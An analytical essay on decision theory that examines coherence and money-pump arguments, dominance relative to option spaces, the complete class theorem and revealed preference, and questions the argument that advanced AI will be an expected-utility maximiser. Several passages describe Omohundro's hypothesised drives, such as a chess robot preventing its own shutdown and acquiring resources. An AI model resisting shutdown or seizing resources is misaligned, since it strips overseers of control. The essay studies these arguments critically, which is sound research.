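# Coherence relative to an option space, and arguments for AI risk

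## Preferences, expected utility and money pumps

Decision theory is the study of how the preferences, beliefs and choices of an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, fit together. Decision theorists call an agent coherent when all its choices maximise expected utility. This means there is some way of scoring the possible results such that the agent always picks the option with the highest average score, with each result weighted by its probability. Since 2007, writers on AI risk have used this idea to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an incoherent system would needlessly give up things it values, that an advanced system would not do this, and that a coherent system would probably gather power and resist shutdown.

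The prediction that an advanced AI "will be coherent" is incomplete unless we say which options it covers. An option is anything an agent can choose, such as an act, a trade or a whole plan. A menu is the set of options open to the agent at one choice, and the option space is all the menus and plans over which someone judges the agent's choices. A shopper can choose consistently among loaves of bread and still pay a fee every month to cycle through the same three insurance policies. Whether that shopper is coherent depends on whether the option space includes insurance. For AI systems, option spaces vary much more in size. A developer who compares pairs of chatbot replies is considering a small option space, while someone who worries about a system that rewrites its own software is considering an enormous one.

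### Preferences and utilities

A preference is a comparison between options. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the agent's choices, while many economists identify it with the pattern of those choices. The formal treatment, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, starts from the relation of holding one option to be at least as good as another. The agent prefers A to B if it holds A to be at least as good as B but not B to be at least as good as A. If it holds each to be at least as good as the other, it is indifferent between them.

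Suppose the preference relation covers every pair in a finite set of options and has no cycles, including cycles in which some of the steps are ties. We can then rank the options from worst to best and give better options higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order, so they are not enough for decisions under risk. For example, suppose two options score 2 and 4, and two others score 0 and 5. A gamble with an even chance of either option in the first pair averages 3, and the same gamble on the second pair averages 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the order of the four options stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, at 5.

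To get numbers that one can sensibly average, the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, brought in lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are about, under some stated description of the world. Imagine a traveller who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok is

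1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The end points are a free choice, as they are for temperature scales. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes to 4, and the relative size of the gaps is unchanged. In general, a lottery L that yields the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

and an expected utility maximiser takes, from every menu, a lottery for which this sum is highest.

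### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The traveller's scores presuppose that the traveller already judges lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive this way of judging lotteries from four conditions on preferences, called axioms.

| Axiom | Condition on the agent's preferences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | Between Bangkok and a coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam, the traveller always has a verdict, even if it is an exact tie. |
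| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. | A traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam. |
| Independence | If the agent prefers L to M, it prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M, provided the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery. | A 10% chance of Cardiff beats a 10% chance of Bangkok, if the other 90% means staying at home either way. |
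| Continuity | If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse. | A high enough chance of Cardiff makes the risk of Amsterdam worth taking over a sure trip to Bangkok; a low enough chance does not. |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, the agent considers L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes trivially satisfies the axioms, and any choice fits its preferences. Calling an agent coherent is therefore informative only if its utility function ranks some outcomes above others.

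The phrase "any lotteries" covers a very large domain. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, builds it up step by step. Every outcome is a gamble, and so is every probability mix of finitely many gambles, so the domain includes lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Even a coarse version contains more choices than anyone has faced. If the three cities are the only outcomes and probabilities must be whole percentages, there are 5,151 lotteries, which make 13,263,825 pairs. A traveller who compared one pair every second, day and night, would need about five months to finish. With ten cities, there are more than four trillion lotteries. The theorem allows every probability between 0 and 1, so its domain is infinite.

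A traveller or an AI system only ever faces a small fraction of these menus. The preferences in the theorem are mostly hypothetical, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo stressed in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). They are preferences at a single moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. An observer who sees the agent take one lottery and receive one outcome cannot go back to see what it would have done with the others.

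The axioms are also more demanding in some domains than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness is fairly plausible when all the options are investment portfolios. It is much less plausible when the agent must rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

### A taxi ride in a circle

A common argument for the axioms describes what happens to someone who violates them. The best-known example concerns transitivity. In writing on AI, it goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes a driver who circles endlessly between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found AI alignment as a field, retold it with taxis in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and Ngo priced each ride at $50.

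Let the agent prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, each strongly enough to pay $50 for the move. It starts in San Francisco with $500. It pays for a taxi to Berkeley and has $450, pays for another to San Jose and has $400, then pays for a third to San Francisco and has $350. It is back where it began and $150 poorer. No utility function over combinations of a city and a sum of money fits these choices, since it would have to satisfy

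u(San Francisco, $350) > u(San Jose, $400) > u(Berkeley, $450) > u(San Francisco, $500),

and an agent that values money at all ranks San Francisco with $500 above San Francisco with $350.

A strategy is a plan for what the agent does at every choice it may face. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Riding round the circle is dominated, because staying at home leaves the agent in the same city with $150 more. Decision theorists call a series of offers like these taxi rides a money pump, because the agent finds each offer acceptable but the offers together leave it worse off by its own preferences. An agent is exploitable if the offers it could in fact receive include a money pump. The loss may be tiny, as in Yudkowsky's pizza version, where someone pays one cent to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then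 swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, and has lost a cent.

The $150 is a loss only under certain conditions, which concern the agent's options at least as much as its preferences. Every ride must be available. If no taxi runs from Berkeley to San Jose, the agent pays $50 to reach Berkeley and stays there, which is a good purchase by its own preferences. The agent must also be able to stay where it is. Ngo mentions this condition only in a parenthesis, but it matters a lot. If the agent has to take the next taxi out of each city, at $50 whichever way it goes, then any three rides cost $150 and going in a circle is no more expensive than taking another route.

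Finally, the money pump example assumes that returning to San Francisco is the same outcome as never having left. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. That person has good reason to pay for the same round trip every week. Their preferences aren't circular, because being in San Francisco on a working day and being there on a Saturday are different outcomes. The money pump example also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed during the trip, and that it judges each ride without looking ahead to the next.

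### Representation theorems and money-pump arguments

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem. Preferences satisfy a list of axioms exactly when some utility function represents them. The theorem doesn't involve trades, money or the passage of time. Applied to the agent in the taxi, it shows that no utility function fits the agent's preferences, but not whether the agent ever loses anything.

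A money-pump argument links violating an axiom to suffering a loss, but it needs further premises about which offers the agent receives and in what order, what it knows about them in advance, what else it could have done, and how it chooses when one choice leads to another. These premises may hold for some agents and not others. Each axiom also needs its own argument, and some of these arguments are stronger than others. Philosophers dispute whether any money pump shows that an agent must have complete preferences, and the known argument for continuity does not establish a sure loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to remove a one-in-ten risk of disaster and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This looks odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for each cent.

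Writers on AI often use one name for both kinds of result. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, introduces its subject as theorems according to which an agent must be consistent in some way or suffer a penalty. The entry lists the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which involves no penalty. That theorem belongs to another class the entry describes, in which certain properties of decisions or beliefs correspond to a certain mathematical structure. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, also on the list, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes a utility function over outcomes and derives consistent beliefs. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker combines bets so that the agent loses however events turn out, also concern the agent's probabilities.

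Yudkowsky's essay argues from waste to something like utility. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three, so no single exchange rate explains her trades. If she had refused all three, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. Yudkowsky generalises that if no consistent relative values can explain a set of trades, some rearrangement of them would have left Alice with more of one fruit and no less of any other. The argument assumes that the rearranged trades were available to her, but not how much she likes apples compared with oranges.

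### The argument about advanced AI

The argument that connects all this with AI risk has four steps.

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected utility function follows a dominated strategy, or will follow one if it meets the right offers.
2. Advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.
4. Expected utility maximisers tend to seek power and to resist shutdown.

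Authors differ over how strong they make the opening premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that an agent that violates the axioms is susceptible to losing things it values. The agent actually loses them when the offers arrive. A system can act as an expected utility maximiser without containing a utility function or calculating with one. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as a fixed budget allows. An observer can describe the administrator's spending as if every life had the same price, perhaps $500,000, even if the administrator finds the idea of such a price repugnant and has never named one.

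The argument took shape in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where Omohundro argued that systems which improve themselves converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. He conceded that one can hardly assume a given set of axioms for a machine with a complicated history, and thought it a stronger argument to show that violating the axioms leaves the system worse off. He therefore based the case on what he called "vulnerabilities", places where a system uses up resources with no benefit by its own standards. These resources are space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work. Almost any goal requires some of each, so a system that finds a vulnerability in itself has a reason to remove it.

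The talk also answers the question of which options count. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, natural selection would have favoured the birds that ignored them. On this account, evolution makes animals rational only in the situations that actually occur, whereas a self-improving system will consider all possibilities in advance. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk on the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, repeats the claim with the proviso that the system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities if this does not take too many resources. Apart from that proviso, Omohundro's option space includes nearly everything that could happen to the system.

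In the same talks, Omohundro argued that an agent that maximises utility could be dangerous. His example is a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. The robot cannot win games while it is switched off, so it will act to prevent shutdown, although its programmer never gave it that aim. More matter and energy would help it win more games, so it will try to get them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and listed four: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. An agent follows them unless its goals explicitly reward doing otherwise.

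Yudkowsky's conclusion is more guarded. He concedes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, so even a powerful system may go in circles somewhere. He claims that strong optimisation will remove the circles that humans can notice, so the system will look to us as though it had consistent preferences. This prediction concerns coherence over the options that human observers can think of and check, a much smaller space than the one Omohundro had in mind.

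## Coherent over some options, inefficient over more

Choices that are perfectly coherent over a small set of options can be very poor once we consider more options. So a system could look consistent to human observers, as Yudkowsky predicts, and still fall far short of what Omohundro expected.

To put this exactly, suppose the agent cares about several things, such as its stocks of several goods, and write vᵢ(s) for how much of the i-th thing it gets by following strategy s. Strategy t dominates strategy s if

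vᵢ(t) ≥ vᵢ(s) for every i, and vᵢ(t) > vᵢ(s) for at least one i.

An agent is efficient relative to a set of strategies if no strategy in the set dominates the one it follows. The central claim is that an agent can be coherent over an option space and efficient relative to the strategies in it, even though a larger set contains a strategy that would give the agent far more of everything it cares about.

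### Unexploitable agents that waste what they have

An agent can easily become unexploitable by refusing every trade. For example, a farmer who turns down all offers on principle can't be money-pumped. But if the farmer has a barn full of grain and a leaking roof, the grain will rot, even though selling a tenth of it would have paid for a new roof.

The farmer isn't coherent either. When a neighbour offers ten free sacks of grain, the farmer refuses those too, even though any utility function that rises with the amount of grain ranks accepting above refusing. So an agent can be unexploitable without being coherent or anywhere near efficient.

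An agent that is coherent over a narrow option space can still be money-pumped when more options become available. Suppose a taxi passenger has circular preferences among San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose. As long as nobody offers a ride between San Jose and San Francisco, all the passenger's choices fit one utility function. If a taxi company opens that route, the passenger becomes exploitable, even though their preferences haven't changed.

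Demski draws a related contrast in *Complete Class* (2018). Money-pump and Dutch book arguments expose a fault in an agent by exploiting it. Another kind of argument exposes the fault by showing the agent a better strategy. Demski thinks this second kind gives decision theory a firmer foundation, since an agent has no practical reason to arrange its decisions around bets that exist only in a thought experiment. I would add that the better strategy has to be one the agent can adopt.

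### Two sites, two products

An agent has five hours of work at each of two sites. An hour at site A makes either 10 widgets or 2 gadgets. An hour at site B makes 4 of either. The agent makes gadgets at A and widgets at B, which gives it 20 widgets and 10 gadgets. The table compares this with the other schedules that make only one product at each site. The last two columns show the value of the output if a gadget is worth two widgets, and the number of complete kits if a kit consists of two widgets and a gadget.

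| A makes | B makes | Widgets | Gadgets | Value in widgets | Kits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gadgets | widgets | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| widgets | widgets | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| gadgets | gadgets | 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| widgets | gadgets | 50 | 20 | 90 | 20 |

If the agent changes the schedule only at site A, each hour it moves from gadgets to widgets gains 10 widgets and loses 2 gadgets. If it changes the schedule only at site B, each hour it moves from widgets to gadgets gains 4 gadgets and loses 4 widgets. Either change gives more of one product but less of the other, so no one-site change dominates the present schedule. But if the agent moves one hour at each site, it gains 6 widgets and 2 gadgets. If it moves all ten hours, five at each site, it makes 50 widgets and 20 gadgets, which is more than twice as many widgets and exactly twice as many gadgets as before.

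The agent makes 2 gadgets at A when it could make 10 widgets, so it must value a gadget at 5 widgets or more. It makes 4 widgets at B when it could make 4 gadgets, so it must value a gadget at 1 widget or less. No fixed exchange rate satisfies both conditions for an agent that wants more of each product.

The agent's choices among one-site changes can still be coherent. Suppose it sells kits and cares only about how many it can complete. It can now complete 10. Moving hours at A alone leaves it short of gadgets, and moving hours at B alone leaves it short of widgets, so the present schedule is the best it can reach by changing one site. One utility function, the number of kits, fits all its choices over that option space. But the same function ranks the present schedule far below what the agent could get by changing both sites.

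A graph with widgets on the horizontal axis and gadgets on the vertical axis shows how far below the frontier the agent's output is. The four schedules in the table are the corners of a parallelogram, and schedules that divide a site's hours fill in the rest. The frontier, made up of the outputs that no other available output dominates, is the parallelogram's two upper edges. It runs from 30 gadgets and no widgets to 50 widgets and 20 gadgets, then bends down more steeply to 70 widgets and no gadgets. Moving along the first edge gains five widgets for each gadget given up, while moving along the second gains only one. The agent's output is the corner opposite the bend, deep inside the frontier.

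If the agent keeps its mix of two widgets to one gadget, its maximum output is where w = 2g meets the gentle edge of the frontier, g = 30 − w/5. This gives g = 150/7, or about 21.4 gadgets and 42.9 widgets. The agent could produce this by making only gadgets at B and spending about 43 minutes on gadgets at A. It actually makes 10 gadgets, which is 7/15, or about 47%, of what its own product mix allows.

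Economists usually use trade between countries to explain comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should make the goods that require it to give up the least of other goods. John Wentworth's *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* applies the principle to a dictator who wants as much construction as possible on an archipelago that cannot trade because of an embargo. The dictator must still feed the builders, and should grow bananas on the islands where this displaces the least construction. A dictator who gets this wrong ends up with fewer buildings, even though nobody profits from the mistake.

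The loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an hour at A makes 100 widgets or 1 gadget, and an hour at B makes 1 widget or 100 gadgets. If an agent makes gadgets at A and widgets at B, still no change at a single site dominates its schedule, but it makes only 1% of what it would make by swapping which product it makes at each site.

Checking larger combinations helps only if they are large enough. Suppose an agent runs twenty sites arranged in a circle, each with its own product. An hour's work at any site makes either one unit of that site's product or two units of the next site's. At present every site makes its own product, so an hour's work everywhere yields one unit of each. If every site switched, it would yield two of each. But if one site doesn't switch, no other site makes the next site's product, so the next site can't switch any of its time without reducing the supply. The same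 then holds for the site after that, and so on round the circle. Any change that leaves even one site alone therefore reduces the supply of at least one product. If each site must either stay or switch completely, the present schedule has 1,048,575 alternatives, and the only one that dominates it is the one in which every site switches.

### What happens when we add alternatives

The two-site example shows that an undominated strategy can become dominated when we count more alternatives, but adding alternatives can't make a dominated strategy undominated. Let S be a set of strategies, let T be a set that contains S, and suppose that t dominates s, where both are in S. Whether t dominates s depends only on how those two strategies do in each respect, so adding other strategies doesn't change it. Since t is also in T, s is dominated in T as well. So a strategy that is undominated in T is undominated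 in every subset of T that contains it.

Finding one better alternative shows that the agent is inefficient relative to every set of options that includes that alternative, but a search that finds none supports efficiency only relative to the strategies searched. Tests on observed choices have the same limit.

The proof assumes that the things the agent cares about stay fixed. Adding to them can make a dominated strategy undominated, which adding options cannot do. Suppose that making widgets wears out the machines at A, and the agent cares about their condition. The schedule with 50 widgets and 20 gadgets then leaves those machines in worse condition than the agent's own schedule does, so it no longer dominates.

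Whether a statistical procedure is undominated also depends on the standard of comparison. Statisticians call a procedure admissible if no other procedure dominates it, and Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare four meanings of this term. One concerns a procedure's expected losses, and another concerns whether a researcher can draw valid conclusions at any time while data are still coming in. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that none of the four classes of admissible procedures contains any of the others. Someone who calls a procedure undominated therefore needs to specify the standard as well as the set of rivals.

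### From undominated points to prices and probabilities

Yudkowsky used the example of Alice's fruit to argue that inconsistent exchange rates lead to waste. The geometry behind his argument also explains why an agent that wastes nothing must act as if it had consistent rates. A set of points is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The possible outputs of the two sites form a convex set because the agent can divide its hours between the sites in any proportion.

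If a point in a convex set is undominated, the set contains none of the points that would dominate it. Those points form a convex region above and to the right of it on the graph, and a theorem of geometry guarantees that a straight line can separate two convex regions that do not overlap. The same reasoning holds with three goods, where the line becomes a plane, and with more, where it becomes a hyperplane.

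The slope of this line is an exchange rate between the goods. We can express it as a list of weights wᵢ, and the undominated point then maximises the weighted sum

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

over the whole set. No weight is negative, since the dominating region extends without limit towards more of every good. At the bend in the two-site frontier, any rate from one to five widgets per gadget works. On the gentle edge only five works, and on the steep edge only one. No rate works at the agent's own point.

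These weights also let separate sites coordinate. Wentworth supposes that, for an economy as a whole, an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a banana 3. A grower who could use the same resources to produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana should choose the orange, because the alternatives are worth only 1 and 0.75. If everyone follows such prices, the economy reaches its frontier without anyone comparing complete schedules. This works only if resources are divisible, producers do not affect one another's output and returns do not increase with scale. It also requires the right prices, which depend on what all the producers could do together.

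When the set of options is not convex, an undominated choice may not fit any single price per life. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example in which the hospital administrator has $4 million left. One project would save 15 lives for $5 million, and another would save 8 for $4 million. The administrator can afford only the second, and so pays $500,000 per life while passing up lives at about $333,000 each. This choice is not a mistake, but if the hospital could buy four fifths of the larger project, it would save 12 lives for the same $4 million, and the smaller project would be dominated.

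The complete class theorem applies this geometry to policies, which specify what an agent does after each observation it might make. The coordinates are possible worlds instead of goods, and a policy's score in a world is its expected utility if that world is the actual one. In *Complete Class*, Demski illustrates the idea with two worlds. One action is worth 2 in both. A second is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the other, and a third has these values reversed. None of the three dominates another, but no assignment of probabilities to the worlds favours the action worth 2, since one of the others always has an expected utility of at least 5.5.

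This mismatch disappears if the agent can choose at random. A coin toss between the two riskier actions is worth 5.5 in each world, so it dominates the action worth 2. Any mixture that gives each riskier action a probability above one ninth also dominates it. Allowing random choice makes the set of policies convex, which adds the alternatives that make the action worth 2 inefficient.

The complete class theorem is that, for finitely many worlds, observations and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every world a positive chance. The separating plane supplies the weights, which have the form of probabilities once we rescale them to add up to one. Conversely, a policy that maximises expected utility under such a distribution is undominated, because any policy that did at least as well in every world and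 better in one would have a higher expected utility. A complete class is a collection of policies such that every policy outside it is dominated by one inside.

The probabilities in the theorem need not be the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in the first of Demski's worlds and takes the action worth 1 there and 10 in the other. By its own beliefs, this action has an expected value of 1.09, while another has 9.91. Its choice is still undominated, because no alternative does as well in the unlikely world. An observer can explain the choice by attributing different beliefs to the agent, but an agent can avoid dominated policies without acting on its own beliefs.

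The geometry does not depend on uncertainty either. Demski points out that if the coordinates stand for people, the same reasoning yields a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, on which an undominated collective decision maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result is harder to prove when there are infinitely many possibilities. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) explains that Abraham Wald's original theorems in this field rely on strong assumptions about compactness and continuity, which roughly exclude gaps and jumps in the decision problem.

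The complete class theorem assumes utilities within each world. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) does not, and instead considers a leader who must appoint a successor. The leader is a consequentialist in the sense that its choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries before it. It is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same results as the leader would, the leader's choice leads to those results. The paper proves that consequentialists who are stable in every possible succession maximise expected utility.

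Suppose the leader is inconsistent, in that it declined to shift some probability from tea to coffee in one situation and declined to shift the same amount from coffee to tea in another. The proof then constructs two successions that offer the leader the same list of lotteries but put the like-minded candidate at a different place on the list. Stability requires the leader to choose differently in the two successions, while a consequentialist must make the same choice in both. The result therefore depends on a very rich option space, which includes successions designed for the proof. A leader who appoints one successor from three candidates may never face such successions.

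### Offered, conceivable and feasible options

In the two-site example, we could simply list the schedules. For people and AI systems, "option space" could mean at least three different things, and writers often switch between them without saying so.

Offered options are those that training or the world puts before the agent. Conceivable options are those the agent can think of and evaluate with the computation it has. Feasible options are everything the agent could physically do, including changing or binding itself. Suppose a manager asks the agent each morning what to make at site A and each afternoon what to make at site B. The offered options are then the products at one site. A joint schedule is conceivable if the agent can work out what both sites would produce together. Rebuilding the machines at site A is feasible if the agent has the tools, even if it never thinks of doing so.

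When a programmer asks an AI system to choose between two repairs to a piece of software, the system has two offered options. If it can also type commands into the computer, its feasible options include every command the machine will accept. A single line of 40 ordinary keyboard characters can take more than 10⁷⁹ forms, so no system could evaluate them all one by one. The options the system can conceive of lie somewhere between these extremes, and change with its knowledge and time to think.

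An agent can conceive of options that aren't feasible, such as a plan that depends on a key it has lost. It can also have feasible options that it can't identify. Someone in front of a locked safe can physically dial the right combination, but if they don't know the numbers, they can't tell which combination will open it. Whether "open the safe" is one of their options depends on whose information we use.

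Philosophers have found it hard to define options in a way that fits both what an agent knows and what it can in fact do. Schwarz (2020) argues that an agent's options should contain no information the agent is unsure of, yet should be detailed enough to distinguish all the acts available to it. These demands often conflict, and Schwarz proposes special "virtual" propositions as the objects of choice. Mullen (2018) addresses the puzzle that an option must be available both from the agent's point of view and in fact, and resolves it in favour of the agent's point of view by identifying options with decisions. That suits a theory of what an agent ought to choose, but someone who wants to know how much an agent is wasting, or what it might do after it learns more, also has to consider acts that it cannot yet identify.

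### Is this trivial?

An economist might reply that this is already well known. Every optimum is relative to constraints, and relaxing them can make a good choice look bad. A household that spends its income perfectly would do better with twice the income, but nobody would call it inefficient for that reason.

This is logically correct, and the asymmetry proof takes only a few lines. But the two-site agent does not need more income to do better. The better schedule uses the same ten hours and the same machines, and each half of it was already available at its own site. The agent only needs to be able to consider both halves together. In the circle of twenty sites, an agent could examine every change to nineteen of them and still miss the change that doubles its output. The household comparison does not show that good choices made separately can add up to such a bad result.

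The objection also leaves open what counts as a constraint. If we count every limit on an agent's attention, knowledge and habits, the only strategy left is the one it follows, so every agent is efficient, but probably no agent is efficient if we count only the laws of physics. A prediction that advanced AI will be efficient is informative only between these extremes, and how informative it is depends on which limits we expect the system to overcome.

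An argument for AI risk can go wrong here even if each of its steps is true on some reading. Training gives a developer reason to expect that a system will stop choosing dominated strategies among the options available in training. But the conclusion that the system will resist shutdown concerns options such as disabling a switch, which may never have been available in training. The argument therefore requires a reason to think that efficiency will extend from the smaller set of options to the larger one, and the asymmetry proof shows that logic alone can't provide that reason.

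## What choices from a limited set of menus can show

Logic alone can't tell us whether an agent that wastes nothing when choosing among a few options will also waste nothing among many, but we can also watch what the agent chooses. Economists have studied since the 1930s what a record of choices reveals about the chooser's preferences. Their results apply to any chooser and depend heavily on which menus the record contains.

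### Three items and two menus

A revealed preference is one we infer from what an agent chooses when an alternative was available. Suppose an agent chooses between x and y, and then between y and z. If it picks x and then y, it reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z. Four pairs of choices are possible, and some ranking fits each of them. If the agent turns down y both times, for example, any ranking with y at the bottom fits. So no choices from these two menus can show that the agent is incoherent.

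Adding the menu {x, z} gives eight ways to choose from the three menus. Six correspond to the six possible rankings of three items, and the other two are circular, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. So an agent with circular preferences, like the taxi passenger, passes the test with the first two menus but fails it once the third is added.

With more items, we can draw each item as a dot and each menu of two as a line between dots. The choices can form a cycle only if the lines form a closed loop. A chain of 99 menus connects 100 items without any loop, so an agent's 99 choices from those menus cannot contradict each other. Adding a menu for any of the other 4,851 pairs makes a contradiction possible.

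As with dominated strategies, an agent that fails on a limited set of menus also fails on any wider set that includes them, because choices from the added menus can't remove a cycle already in the record. An agent that passes on the limited set may still fail on the wider one, because the added choices can create a cycle.

All this treats each choice as a strict preference. But an agent that is indifferent between the three items could also choose in a circle, and total indifference fits any record of choices, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. An observer therefore needs a way to rule out ties. The economist Marcel Richter's solution, from 1966, is to record every option that the agent finds acceptable on each menu. Any option left off this list is strictly worse than those on it. A complete and transitive preference relation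 then explains the record if and only if no circle of "at least as good" comparisons contains a strict one. This holds for menus of any size and options of any kind.

### Afriat's theorem

When economists study shoppers, they usually rule out ties by assuming that the shopper always wants more of something. Let pₜ be the list of prices on occasion t and xₜ the bundle of goods the shopper buys, so the bundle costs pₜ·xₜ. If another bundle y would have cost no more than xₜ, the shopper has revealed that xₜ is at least as good as y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought y and something else.

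A record satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if these comparisons contain no cycle in which x₁ is revealed at least as good as x₂, x₂ at least as good as x₃, and so on up to xₙ, while xₙ is revealed strictly better than x₁. A shopper who maximises a utility function that rises with every good must satisfy GARP, because such a cycle would require the utility of x₁ to be greater than itself.

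In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function fits it, and we can always choose one that is continuous, rises with every good and is concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less. The proof assigns to each purchase a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

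uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Such numbers exist exactly when the record satisfies GARP. We define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all occasions. Any bundle the shopper could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, so its utility is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that xₜ has utility uₜ, so the shopper bought the best affordable bundle.

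Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. A shopper with $12 a day buys 12 apples on Monday and 12 pears on Tuesday. Each purchase would have cost $24 on the other day, so the choices reveal no preference between them. If we set the utility of each purchase to 0 and the value of a dollar on each day to 1, the utility of a apples and b pears is the smaller of a + 2b − 12 and 2a + b − 12. Both purchases score 0, which is the most the shopper could get on either day.

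We could also have given Monday's purchase a utility of 1, so that the shopper prefers 12 apples to 12 pears, or given Tuesday's purchase the 1, so that the shopper prefers the pears. The record is consistent, but we can't use it to predict what the shopper would choose from a menu of 12 apples or 12 pears. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if a record doesn't reveal one bundle to be at least as good as another, some preference that fits the record ranks the first strictly lower.

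A utility function that fits an agent's choices also may not describe what the agent wants. Someone who always spends half their money on left shoes and half on right shoes will satisfy GARP at any prices, because this rule happens to maximise the number of left shoes multiplied by the number of right shoes. If left shoes cost $1 and right shoes cost $2, someone following the rule with $12 will buy six left shoes and three right shoes. If they want pairs, they have only three, when the same money could have bought four.

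### Budgets that cross and budgets that don't

Suppose the fruit shopper instead buys whichever fruit is more expensive that day, 6 pears on Monday and 6 apples on Tuesday. Six apples would have cost only $6 on Monday, so the shopper reveals a strict preference for the pears. Six pears would have cost only $6 on Tuesday, so the shopper also reveals a strict preference for the apples, which violates GARP. By buying apples on Monday and pears on Tuesday, the shopper could have bought the same fruit for half the money, or 12 of each fruit for the full $24.

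Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious a violation is by how much money a trader could extract from it. The trader buys each bundle at the prices where it is cheap and sells it to the shopper at the prices where the shopper buys it. For a cycle of n purchases, the money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of what the shopper spends:

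[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

For the fruit shopper this is

[(12 − 6) + (12 − 6)] / (12 + 12) = 12/24, or 50%.

Violations by real households are much less costly. Echenique and colleagues examined two years of food purchases by 494 households in an American city and found that 396 of them violated GARP at least once. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 of a $213 monthly food bill. The trader who would collect this money is hypothetical, and the study could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explain the violations. Even so, the result shows why it helps to measure how large violations are as well as whether they occur.

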